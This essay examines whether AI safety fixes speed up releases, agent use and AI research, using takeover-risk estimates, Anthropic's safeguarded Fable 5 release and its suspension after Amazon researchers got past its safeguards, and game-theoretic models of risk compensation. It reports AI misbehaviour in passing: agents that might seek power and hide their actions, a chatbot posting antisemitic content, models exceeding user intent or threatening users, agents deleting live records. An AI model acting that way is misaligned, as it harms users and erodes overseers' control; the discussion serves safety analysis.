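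By September 2026 Christiano himself valued time more highly. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that once AI can do all AI research, six months might bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. An average week of that period would bring as much progress as four months of the past decade. Losing a week of preparation beforehand could be serious, since people would have little time to prepare once the period had started.

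Some of the preparation he wants does depend on calendar time. According to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), he thinks AI companies need at least several months, and possibly six to twelve, to secure their systems against theft. He said very unsophisticated intruders had recently got into both OpenAI and Anthropic. If superintelligence is a year away, 8 to 16 weeks is between 15 and 31 per cent of the time left, and four days is about 1 per cent.

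His estimates of the danger rose quickly that autumn. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) said he had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and be made safe. In the September statement he put the risk of losing control at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three. In November he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reported that he called it "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. A week later he told Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10 per cent than to 1, citing hundreds of new mathematical results from AI systems in about a month and METR's estimate of how much Anthropic had sped up.

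None of this shows how much of the danger RLHF caused, and the September statement does not revisit his estimate of a few days. But it makes losing each of those days more serious, and he also seems to expect less from the technique. In *'Sock puppets'*, Field (2026) reported that he and Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer after whom the lectures are named, called RLHF a "temporary band-aid, not a cure".

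Christiano's main technical worry is now that companies use reinforcement learning to train agents to maximize reward, which might lead the agents to seek power and hide what they have done. OpenAI's early work on RLHF was also practice in applying reinforcement learning to large language models. Habryka's estimate of 8 to 16 weeks is based almost entirely on investment and competition, so it leaves out whatever that practice contributed to the agents of 2026.

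## Do fixes lead to earlier release, wider use and faster research?

Christiano and Habryka had to imagine an industry without RLHF to estimate its effect. Companies' decisions in 2025 and 2026 give more direct evidence of the effects of safety fixes. Anthropic held back one very capable model until it had safeguards, then had to withdraw the public version for 19 days because of a weakness. It also replaced most of the human approvals in its programming agent with an automatic check. The critics' argument holds only if fixes like these bring releases forward, widen use or speed up AI research, and the evidence is much better for some of these effects than for others.

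### A model that waited for safeguards

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and work out how to exploit them without help, so the company gave it only to selected partners, who would use it to find and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic hoped eventually to offer models of this class to all its customers, but said it first needed safeguards to "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs" (quoted in Willison 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). As Dai's argument assumes, the company's leaders saw a danger and said publicly that they would wait for a solution.

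Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and described its safeguards as "now robust enough for a general release". Fable 5 had the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use, but stronger safeguards. If a request looked too risky, a weaker model answered it instead. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, said the company was releasing the model at that point largely because it had become more confident in these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*).

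On 12 June the US government applied export controls to both models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), officials had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The order required Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using the models. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. It then trained a new safeguard that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

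The suspension is the clearest case of a fix changing when people could use a model. But in those weeks Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about weaknesses and staff for joint research, and any of these promises may have helped to end the controls.

The fix may also have removed little danger. Anthropic tested eight other models, some much weaker, and found that all could produce the one attack demonstration that Fable 5 had produced for the Amazon researchers. Anthropic had an interest in playing the weakness down. But if it was right, a fix that barely changed the risk allowed one of the world's most capable models back on the market.

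The wait from April to June is harder to interpret. Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public just over a week before it released Fable 5, so it had commercial reasons both to launch and to look careful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report on Mythos Preview, states that the company's policy on catastrophic risks did not require it to withhold the model.

The planned launch also sped up work on the safeguards. In the month before it, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on them by moving staff from other teams. If such work divides evenly, twice the staff can do two months' work in one, so the transfers brought the release forward by a month at most. If an outside researcher had published a useful technique that spring, Anthropic might have needed fewer transfers and released on the same date.

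Anthropic released Fable 5 before the safeguards worked well, writing that it wanted to release the model safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". For a time the weaker model handled most questions about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones, although the safeguards affected fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. In Critch's account, developers hold a product back until it is reliable enough. Anthropic could instead release sooner by making the product less useful, which is closer to Christiano's view that developers weigh several qualities together. Better research on such safeguards might mainly have spared biologists and security engineers some needless refusals.

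Without adequate safeguards, Anthropic would probably have reserved its strongest models for selected partners and continued selling weaker ones to everyone else, though it is hard to say for how long. The company expected similar capabilities to spread to other developers soon, and a rival's release would have put pressure on it to follow. The tests of other models after the suspension do not show how close those rivals were to Mythos. Anthropic says the Amazon technique exposed only routine defensive work and none of the skills that set Mythos apart.

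Only people outside the company had to wait this long. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement and 15 weeks before the public could use Fable 5. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, describes a later model that the company rated somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and planned to use only internally. Safeguards against misuse by customers therefore have little effect on when a company's own researchers get a model. A fix that stops the model damaging the company's systems could matter more, but Anthropic spent just 24 hours checking that the early version was unlikely to do so before letting staff use it.

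### Faults that did not stop a release

Over the 4 July weekend in 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI changed the published instructions for its chatbot, Grok, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler (Czopek, 2025). xAI launched its next model, Grok 4, within days. On 14 July the company announced a US Department of Defense contract worth up to $200 million and a new division to sell Grok to government agencies (Mathews, 2025, *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*).

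Grok's outburst was one of the most visible faults in an AI product, but it delayed neither the launch nor the contract. The department had probably chosen the companies before the outburst, since Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025) noted that it announced awards to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the same day. The contract therefore doesn't show that officials considered the fault and accepted it, though they did go ahead with all four awards after the outburst. *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract* (2025), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, records that she wrote to the department two months later to question the decision.

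Companies have also released models after their own tests found a problem. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 although it went beyond what users intended more often than its predecessor. Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm due to misalignment from "very low" to "low" before releasing Fable 5.1. After its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, Microsoft limited the length of conversations but kept the chatbot running.

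Leaders therefore wait for some visible problems and not others. They held back Mythos because strangers could use it to attack systems that millions of people depend on. Offensive posts, an agent that oversteps its instructions and a small rise in an estimated risk did not have the same effect. The record supports Dai's assumption about legible problems better for misuse, such as help with biological weapons, than for signs that an AI has dangerous aims of its own. These few cases may understate how willing companies are to wait, because unannounced delays leave no public trace.

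The safeguards on Fable 5 are a form of robustness because they have to keep working when users try to defeat them. Robustness to hostile users therefore has a better documented effect on release dates than work on offensive language or side effects does. This fits Critch's low rating of robustness research.

### Why small gains in reliability matter

Fixes can also lead people to use a model more after its release. This matters most for agents, because the chance of a mistake grows with the length of the task. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the task, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. It then has at least a 50% chance of completing tasks of up to ln 0.5/ln p steps, and at least an 80% chance for tasks of up to ln 0.8/ln p steps.

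| Success at each step | Success on a 100-step task | Longest task with a 50% chance | Longest task with an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | About 69 steps | About 22 steps |
| 99.5% | 61% | About 138 steps | About 45 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | About 693 steps | About 223 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | About 6,930 steps | About 2,230 steps |

Someone who asks a chatbot single questions would hardly notice if its accuracy rose from 99 to 99.9 per cent, but the same improvement at each step makes it practical to leave an agent alone on tasks ten times as long. Learning to catch mistakes helps just as much. An agent that errs on 1 per cent of steps, but notices and repairs nine out of ten of those errors, is as reliable as one that errs a tenth as often.

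Real agents do not fail quite so evenly. METR measures software tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and estimates the task lengths at which a model's chance of success falls to 80 per cent and to 50 per cent. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* argues that the 80 per cent figure is more useful for deciding how much work to hand over without review. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the estimates were about 70 minutes at 80 per cent and 12 hours at 50 per cent. For GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, they were about 55 minutes at 80 per cent and six and a half hours at 50 per cent.

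For Opus 4.6, the 80 per cent figure was only a tenth of the 50 per cent figure. If mistakes occurred at a constant rate, it would have been about a third, or nearly four hours. The gap is probably because models find some short tasks too hard and some long ones easy, so their failures are concentrated in particular kinds of work. If so, making an agent slightly more careful at every step would help less than a constant rate of mistakes would imply. Someone deciding whether to leave an agent unattended also needs to know which tasks it is bad at.

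Agents have improved quickly since then. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that METR had found Mythos Preview able to work for at least 16 hours, close to the limit of what METR's tests could measure. In Anthropic's records, Claude succeeded in 76 per cent of sessions on the most open-ended programming tasks in May 2026, up from 26 per cent six months earlier. However, a Claude model judged which sessions succeeded, and the mix of tasks may have changed.

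By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research had also become harder to measure. But Xu and colleagues found that higher scores do not guarantee consistent performance in ordinary work.

### Who was waiting for a safer agent?

Making agents more reliable increases their use only if unreliability was limiting it. For much of the economy, other obstacles may matter more. In the US Census Bureau's business survey for the winter of 2023–24, the most common reason firms gave for not using AI was that it did not apply to their business. But the survey took place a year before Anthropic released its programming agent, Claude Code, and non-users' answers are weak evidence about firms that already use agents and are deciding how far to trust them.

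Some of Anthropic's customers describe that decision in *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026). Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, disliked having to approve each of Claude Code's actions, but the company thought letting them skip approval altogether was too dangerous for security and legal reasons. Anthropic then introduced auto mode, in which an automatic check handles most approvals and blocks actions that look harmful. One Nuro engineer has since started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three finished code changes in the morning. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, said employees no longer have to watch their agents for hours.

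A vendor chose these customers to promote its product, so they are not a fair sample. But Nuro's account describes what critics expect, a firm refusing a way of working until a safety feature makes it acceptable. It also suggests that others would have supplied the feature if Anthropic had not, because the Nuro engineer had started building a substitute before auto mode existed and abandoned it when auto mode arrived.

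Anthropic made auto mode the default for most subscribers from 14 August 2026. According to Vorwerck, across all use of Claude Code, the agent now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. Users therefore supervise it much less from moment to moment.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that, among business customers, people who had adopted auto mode shipped about 25 per cent more code changes. Anthropic did not assign people to auto mode at random, so the keenest programmers may have turned it on first, and they might have shipped more anyway. The number of changes also does not measure their value. Anthropic sells the tool and benefits from greater use, so it has a reason to present the figures favourably.

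Anthropic also compared the harm done with manual approval and in auto mode. It had a model grade sessions from May and June that its safety monitoring had flagged, judging how serious any damage was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious damage that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database, appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

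These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose people run 10,000 sessions in each mode. If the monitoring flags 100 sessions in each, the percentages imply about six harmful sessions under manual approval and two in auto mode. If it flags 100 manual sessions and 300 automatic ones, they imply about six and seven. The comparison is encouraging, but it does not give the chance of serious harm in an ordinary session.

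Manual approval often gave less protection than it seemed to. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives a cleaner comparison with auto mode. Partway through a programming session, the researchers asked each tester to approve a plainly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 13.6 per cent refused, while auto mode blocked the same commands 89 per cent of the time. The testers had none of their own work at stake, so they were probably less careful than people usually are. But people using Claude Code for real work still approve 97 per cent of the requests they see.

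Many users had already loosened the checks without waiting for a safer option. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks turned off, and about half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval. For people who had turned the checks off, moving to auto mode adds supervision and makes the agent safer, without giving them any more freedom to leave it unattended.

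The effect on use therefore depends on who decides. A firm with security staff and lawyers may forbid unattended agents until it trusts the safeguards, but an individual who is tired of approving commands can turn the checks off in seconds. Shumer had chosen a mode that gave Codex considerable autonomy before it erased his files. The critics' account fits cautious firms well, but without a fix, individuals like him mostly have more accidents.

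Firms that adopt such a feature also limit how far they trust it. Nuro's engineers still forbid the most dangerous commands outright, and one engineer at the software company Gusto goes back to approving each action when he works on live systems. Anthropic recommends the same for high-stakes changes. Auto mode therefore probably increases use mainly in work where mistakes are easy to undo.

### From better agents to faster research

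The people who build AI models use agents heavily, so a more dependable agent can speed up the development of its successors even if it doesn't affect sales. Suppose a task takes an engineer ten hours by hand. Checking an agent's attempt takes one hour, and if the attempt has failed, the engineer does the task by hand. If the agent's success rate is s, the task takes 1 + 10(1 − s) hours on average.

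The agent would make the engineer only 1.2 times as fast at the 26 per cent success rate that Anthropic reported for open-ended tasks in late 2025, and 2.9 times as fast at the May 2026 rate of 76 per cent. A perfect agent would make the engineer at most ten times as fast, because the hour of checking would remain. Anthropic says that human code review is already a bottleneck there. Fixes that make it safe to check less could therefore matter more as agents improve.

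Anthropic's engineers use such fixes. Auto mode is the default for all use of Claude Code inside the company. In one long session, it stopped an agent from running commands that would, as a side effect, have shut down training jobs on hundreds of processors. This protected work on new models, and is an instance of the short loop inside the company that Critch described.

Estimates of how much AI speeds up the work vary with what they measure. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) collected several in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. A METR study found that AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, though METR thought this was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated a factor of 1.7 for AI research and development as a whole. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of Anthropic's research staff, the median answer was that Mythos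 Preview let them produce about four times as much, though Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

METR's later estimate that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its earlier rate refers to the company's models, not its staff. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Different ways of analysing the test scores give from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, and adding other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower.

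Outsiders cannot fully check the result. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR has nevertheless disagreed with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

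Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, calculated how much faster researchers would have to improve algorithms for total progress to double. Progress comes from more computing power and from better algorithms. If each used to contribute one unit a year and computing power still does, algorithms must contribute three units, three times as much as before, to raise the total from two to four. If algorithms had instead contributed twice as much as computing power, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast as before.

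Better algorithms in turn depend on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) treats the two as equally important, so progress on algorithms grows with the square root of the work. Making algorithms improve two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much work. Cotra raised this to about ten times, because discoveries get harder once the easy ones have been made. Some Anthropic staff informally report a factor of 12. The agreement is suggestive, but Cotra's estimate depends on a very simple model, and people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

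### The route through revenue

Fixes can also speed up research by bringing in revenue to fund it, though this takes longer. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reported that the safeguards on Fable 5 let Anthropic sell the model to the public at twice the price of its Opus models. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026.

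Such fast growth reduces the time any single fix can save. If revenue grows eightfold a year, a fix that permanently raises it by 10 per cent makes it reach each later level about 17 days sooner (ln 1.1/ln 8 of a year). Computing power would arrive at most 17 days sooner, and the gain would probably be smaller because chips and data centres take time to build.

Anthropic was also short of capacity when it launched Fable 5. It planned to remove the model from ordinary subscriptions after two weeks and restore it once it had enough computing power. When capacity is short, extra customers may compete with researchers for chips. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the acceleration at Anthropic. Revenue still helps pay for research, but AI's direct help to researchers seems to account for more of the recent speed-up.

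### How much of the speed-up comes from safety fixes?

The link from capable agents to faster research is the best supported in the chain, because an outside organisation examined it and several kinds of evidence support it. But those agents improved for many reasons, including larger models and better training, and nobody has measured how much of the speed-up came from safety work. The link from safety work to faster research is inferred from individual cases such as auto mode.

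Cotra's model can give a rough idea of how large it might be. Suppose auto mode adds 25 per cent to the work Anthropic's researchers get done, the same as the gain in code changes that the company reported for its customers. Algorithms would then improve about 12 per cent faster, since the square root of 1.25 is 1.12. They now contribute three of the four units of yearly progress in the first example above, so overall progress would be about 9 per cent faster. A year's progress would take 11 months, and the month saved equals Christiano's highest estimate for the release of ChatGPT.

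The true figure is probably much lower. Code changes are only part of research, and the people who adopted auto mode may have been more productive to begin with. The estimate also assumes researchers would otherwise have approved every action by hand. Anyone who would have turned the checks off gains no speed from auto mode, and may lose a little when it blocks something harmless. By July, OpenAI's Codex also had an automatic review mode, so companies didn't need outside safety researchers to invent such features.

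Some safeguards could even slow research elsewhere. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* reported that Anthropic, concerned about accelerating AI development, launched Fable 5 with limits on its use for developing advanced language models. The limits applied to the model Anthropic sold to others, while its own researchers had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since February.

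## Do developers spend safety gains on taking more risk?

Risk compensation means taking more risk because a safety measure has made each unit of risky activity less dangerous. Economists have argued about it since 1975, when Sam Peltzman claimed that drivers responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously. An AI developer might respond to a safety fix by releasing a more capable model, supervising it less or building its successor faster. This could cancel some or all of the fix's benefit, or even leave the overall risk higher than before. Formal models can produce all three outcomes, and the result depends mostly on what limited the developer's risk-taking before the fix.

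### One developer without rivals

The economist Philip Trammell built a simple model of a single developer whose AI system will either cause a catastrophe or turn out safe. Other people have already done an amount S of safety work. The developer chooses C, which combines how capable the system is and how widely it is deployed. Trammell measures C by its benefit to the developer. A catastrophe is worth zero, and a safe system is worth C + k, where k is the value the developer places on life without AI.

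Let the chance of survival be e^(−C/S). Survival is then certain if C is zero and becomes less likely as C grows. Doubling the safety work allows twice the capability at the same risk. The developer maximises

(C + k) × e^(−C/S).

One more unit of C raises the first factor by a proportion 1/(C + k) and lowers the second by a proportion 1/S. The developer increases C until the two proportions are equal, at C = S − k, or deploys nothing if S is less than k. If it deploys anything, the chance of survival is e^(k/S − 1). The table uses k = 10, first with no limit on capability and then with a limit of 10.

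| Safety work (S) | C without a limit | Survival | C with a limit of 10 | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 20 | 10 | 61% | 10 | 61% |
| 40 | 30 | 47% | 10 | 78% |
| 100 | 90 | 41% | 10 | 90% |

Without a limit, more safety work makes survival less likely. When S doubles from 20 to 40, each unit of capability becomes half as dangerous, so the developer doubles C + k from 20 to 40. Because k is fixed at 10, C triples from 10 to 30.

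Deploying makes sense by the developer's own values, because it raises the expected payoff from 10 to 12.1 when S is 20 and to 18.9 when S is 40. The developer accepts a lower chance of survival in return for a larger benefit, and safety work increases what it gains from that trade. People who share its values would welcome this, but people who care mainly about survival would not.

If k is zero, the developer thinks life without AI is as bad as a catastrophe. It then sets C equal to S, and the chance of survival stays at 37 per cent however much safety work anyone does. This resembles Critch's strict release threshold, under which a fix brings the launch forward without changing the failure rate. If k is negative, the developer thinks life without AI is even worse than a catastrophe. Safety work then helps, though the chance of survival starts very low. With k at −10, doubling S from 20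 to 40 raises it from 22 to 29 per cent. Trammell thinks a positive k is more typical, and safety work can then backfire.

If capability has a limit, the relationship between safety work and the chance of survival is U-shaped. Survival is certain while the system is too dangerous to deploy, becomes less likely once deployment is worthwhile, and becomes more likely again after the developer reaches the limit. Further safety work then only reduces risk, because the developer can't trade it for more capability. Trammell gives aircraft as an example of a technology at this stage, since flying more recklessly would gain passengers very little.

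The percentages depend on the formula. If the chance of survival were 1 − (C/S)², a developer with k at zero would keep that chance at two-thirds instead of 37 per cent. The argument depends on safety work letting the developer increase capability in proportion without adding risk. Trammell does not know how strong the effect is for AI. He thinks compensation is usually only partial, because many activities are near their limits and people take time to react. The delay also makes the effect hard to notice. A researcher who publishes a technique and sees no releases brought forward in the next month has learned little about its long-term effect.

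### Two companies in a race

Competition can have a similar effect even if a company gains nothing from capability except a better chance of beating its rival. Robert Trager and four colleagues studied this with a safety-performance model, which the research group Modeling Cooperation turned into an interactive web tool. In the model, a curve shows the best performance a company can achieve at each level of safety. A safety breakthrough shifts the curve, so a system with the same performance is safer than before. Each company can then give up some of that safety for extra performance. If one does, the other has to follow or fall behind, so both may end up running the same risk as before the breakthrough.

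Companies can no longer turn safety improvements into performance once they reach what Modeling Cooperation calls the performance boundary, where further gains in performance are too expensive. At that point, a safety improvement reduces the risk.

A hypothetical race shows how the boundary matters. Two companies choose capabilities C₁ and C₂, and each wins with a probability proportional to its capability. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−(C₁ + C₂)/S), where S is the amount of safety work. Each company values winning at 1 and values survival, whether or not it wins, at v. If each company chooses its best response to the other, both choose C = S/(2 + 4v). Doubling the safety work then doubles both capabilities and leaves the chance of survival unchanged. The table adds a limit of 5 on each company's capability and compares careless companies, which value only winning (v = 0), with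 careful ones, which value survival as much as winning (v = 1).

| Safety work (S) | Survival with careless companies (v = 0) | Survival with careful companies (v = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37% | 72% |
| 20 | 61% | 72% |
| 30 | 72% | 72% |
| 40 | 78% | 78% |

The careful companies are never in more danger than the careless ones. But tripling the safety work from 10 to 30 doesn't improve their chance of survival, while it nearly doubles that of the careless companies, which are already taking as much risk as they can. Modeling Cooperation reaches the same surprising conclusion, that safety improvements may be most useful when companies are not safety-conscious. If companies are already fairly careful, only the largest improvements are sure to help.

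In some versions of the safety-performance model, a safety improvement raises the total risk. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice. It requires an improvement that works at every level of performance and one particular formula for deciding who wins. In Trammell's model, safety work can backfire even when the developer has no rival, but this result also depends on safety work that protects very capable systems as well as weaker ones.

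### Rival states

Governments face a similar choice when deciding whether to use a new weapon before they fully understand it. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that are still learning to control a technology. Each can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker, safer one. A disaster caused by either state harms both.

In one example, two states are in a race and one starts ahead. Losing the race is 30 per cent as bad as a disaster. If deploying the most powerful version carries less than about a 17 per cent risk of disaster, both states always deploy it. Between 17 and 20 per cent, the trailing state can hold back until it catches up. Above 20 per cent, the leader can hold back too, and if the states draw level they use the weaker version. Research that cuts the risk of each deployment from 21 to 16 per cent therefore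 removes this restraint and makes disaster more likely over the whole race. Below 17 per cent, further improvements help, because the states are already taking all the risk they can.

States that are more hostile to each other hold back only at higher levels of risk, so a safety improvement is more likely to help. This matches the result for careless companies. Stafford and colleagues found the same pattern when a disaster harms only the state that causes it, and when more than two states compete. The percentages come from a preliminary draft and depend on illustrative numbers and the assumption that states settle on the least dangerous stable outcome.

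Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* that races are usually more dangerous when a small performance advantage makes victory much more likely.

### How much of a safety gain the labs give back

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, built a quantitative model of a race between three AI labs, from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to devote to capability research. Safety research gets 5 per cent, and the rest serves customers. A catastrophe at one lab ruins all three. The danger of catastrophe grows with capability and the speed of progress, and falls with safety knowledge. In the model, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by about 64 per cent.

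In Gan's model, three racing labs put half their computing power into capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Gan assumed these figures, taking them from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and adjusted the strength of competition until the labs chose that share. If a common rule set the share that was best for the three labs together, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6 per cent.

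The gap arises because each lab ignores the harm to its rivals and fears losing the commercial prize. If the chance of survival is e^(−H), a racing lab will wait another month only if this lowers H by at least 0.083. Labs acting together would wait the extra month for a reduction of as little as 0.0025. The fear of losing the prize accounts for 0.075 of the racing lab's 0.083.

Gan then made safety research more productive and let the labs respond.

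| Productivity of safety research | Risk if labs keep their old research share | Risk after labs adjust |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 75% |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 66% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 59% |
| 2 times | 32% | 44% |

The faster race cancels 26 to 34 per cent of the safety gain. In terms of the earlier formula, a technique that would prevent 30 per cent of catastrophes at an unchanged pace would prevent only about 20 to 22 per cent at the faster pace.

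Most of the gain survives partly because these labs cannot go much faster. Extra computing power for research brings diminishing returns, so even at the maximum research share of 95 per cent, which they reach when safety research is twice as productive, they would finish only about three months sooner. The fraction of the gain lost also depends on the assumed strength of competition, and Gan does not let the labs choose their spending on safety.

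Requiring more safety research gives a similar result. If every lab must use 25 per cent of its computing power for safety, the labs put all the rest into capability research, and the risk falls only to 54 per cent. Under a common rule on research, the same safety share would lower it to 4 per cent. Gan applies this to the accord on safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026. The accord sets no limit on speed, so in the model it can lower the risk but will not slow the race.

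The number of competitors also affects what companies do with extra money. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a model in which the industry moves resources from safety to speed as the number of companies grows. Above a critical number, companies race even though they expect to be worse off if they succeed. Giving each company more resources always brings the technology sooner, but it raises the danger on one side of that critical number and lowers it on the other. So even if critics are right that popular products fund faster development, the extra money won't necessarily make the technology more dangerous when it arrives.

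Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, found a similar condition for cheaper computing power. In their model, a lab's odds of avoiding disaster are proportional to X^α/p^θ, where X is the computing power it uses for safety and p is its system's performance. Performance rises as the β power of the computing power used for it. For identical labs, cheaper computing power increases the risk if θ is greater than α/β, because the gain in performance then reduces safety by more than the extra computing power used for safety improves it.

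### Safety research that makes waiting worthwhile

Existing safety fixes make speed less dangerous, but the prospect of more gives developers a reason to wait. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied this second effect in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two companies choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. They face no danger while both stay within the level that safety research has made safe. Above that level, a disaster could end both companies' profits.

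Suppose profits grow at a rate G when both companies race, and safety research advances at a fraction g of full speed. If both companies keep to that slower pace, profits grow at gG and nobody takes a risk. For two equal companies that start at the safe level, keeping to that pace is better than racing forever if racing carries a constant yearly hazard of more than (1 − g)G. With G at 20 per cent a year and safety research at half of full speed, that threshold is 10 per cent a year. If safety research reaches 80 per cent of full speed, the threshold falls to 4 per cent, because the companies give up less growth by waiting.

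Each company must also have a reason not to break away and take the lead. Fudenberg and Koh found that faster safety progress allows mutual restraint in more circumstances and makes racing stable in fewer. But it never rules out a race, because two companies may both race if each expects the other to, even when safety research moves almost as fast as development can. Restraint is also harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities, because one can build a larger lead before the other responds.

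As long as the companies show restraint, they use every gain in safety to develop faster, yet the risk stays at zero. This compensation does no harm because they develop no faster than is safe, rather than accepting some risk in exchange for profit.

Gan's model shows a similar effect when safety research is unproductive. At three-quarters of the baseline productivity, waiting achieves so little that the labs put 95 per cent of their computing power into capability research, and the risk is 89 per cent. Raising productivity to the baseline makes them slow down, and the risk falls to 75 per cent. Further gains make them speed up only above the baseline.

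### An experiment with people

*Information in risky technology races* warns against relying too strongly on any one model, including its own, and suggests testing the assumptions. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested such assumptions with 338 people playing in pairs online. Each player represented a company and chose between safe development, which moved it one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who went furthest won a prize worth £2.

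A winner who had made unsafe choices could lose everything earned in the game. The probability of this was the share of the winner's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. From the second round on, players chose the unsafe option 64 per cent of the time in the 10 per cent group and 56 per cent in each of the other two.

Multiplying these shares by the maximums of 10, 60 and 90 per cent gives a typical winner a risk of roughly 6, 33 and 51 per cent respectively. Players facing a maximum of 60 per cent were no more reckless than those facing 90 per cent. Players facing 10 per cent were somewhat more reckless than those facing 60, but their extra recklessness cancelled only about 3 per cent of the reduction in risk from the lower maximum.

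The rules may explain part of this weak response. Against an opponent who always plays safe, a single unsafe choice wins the whole prize. In a nine-round game with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, that choice carries a 10 per cent risk and is well worth taking. Players also had only two options, so anyone already choosing the unsafe one every time could not take more risk. The researchers added the 10 per cent group later, and 69 per cent of its members were South African, compared with 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group. No player could cause a disaster for anyone else.

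Players responded more clearly to each other. A player's odds of making an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just made one. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind took more risks mainly after rounds in which both players had played safe, and this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The researchers had not planned these comparisons in advance. Their two preregistered hypotheses, about the higher risk levels and about players' general attitude to risk, both failed.

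### Developers who also pay for safety

Developers may do less safety work of their own when outsiders do more, an effect economists call crowding out. Developers invest in safety partly because their customers will pay for it. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), businesses that use a model bear the cost of its failures, so its provider can charge more for a safer one.

In the model by Jensen and colleagues, labs choose their own safety spending. A much simpler version, with one lab and fixed performance, also shows crowding out. The risk of disaster is 1/(1 + aX), where X is the lab's spending on safety and a is how productive that spending is. If a disaster would cost the lab W, the lab minimises X + W/(1 + aX), and the resulting risk is 1/√(aW). The table starts with a = 1 and W = 100, then shows the effect of outside researchers making safety spending four times as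 productive.

| Case | Safety spending | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Before the outside research | 9 | 10% |
| After it, if the lab kept spending the same | 9 | 2.7% |
| After it, once the lab adjusts its spending | 4.75 | 5% |
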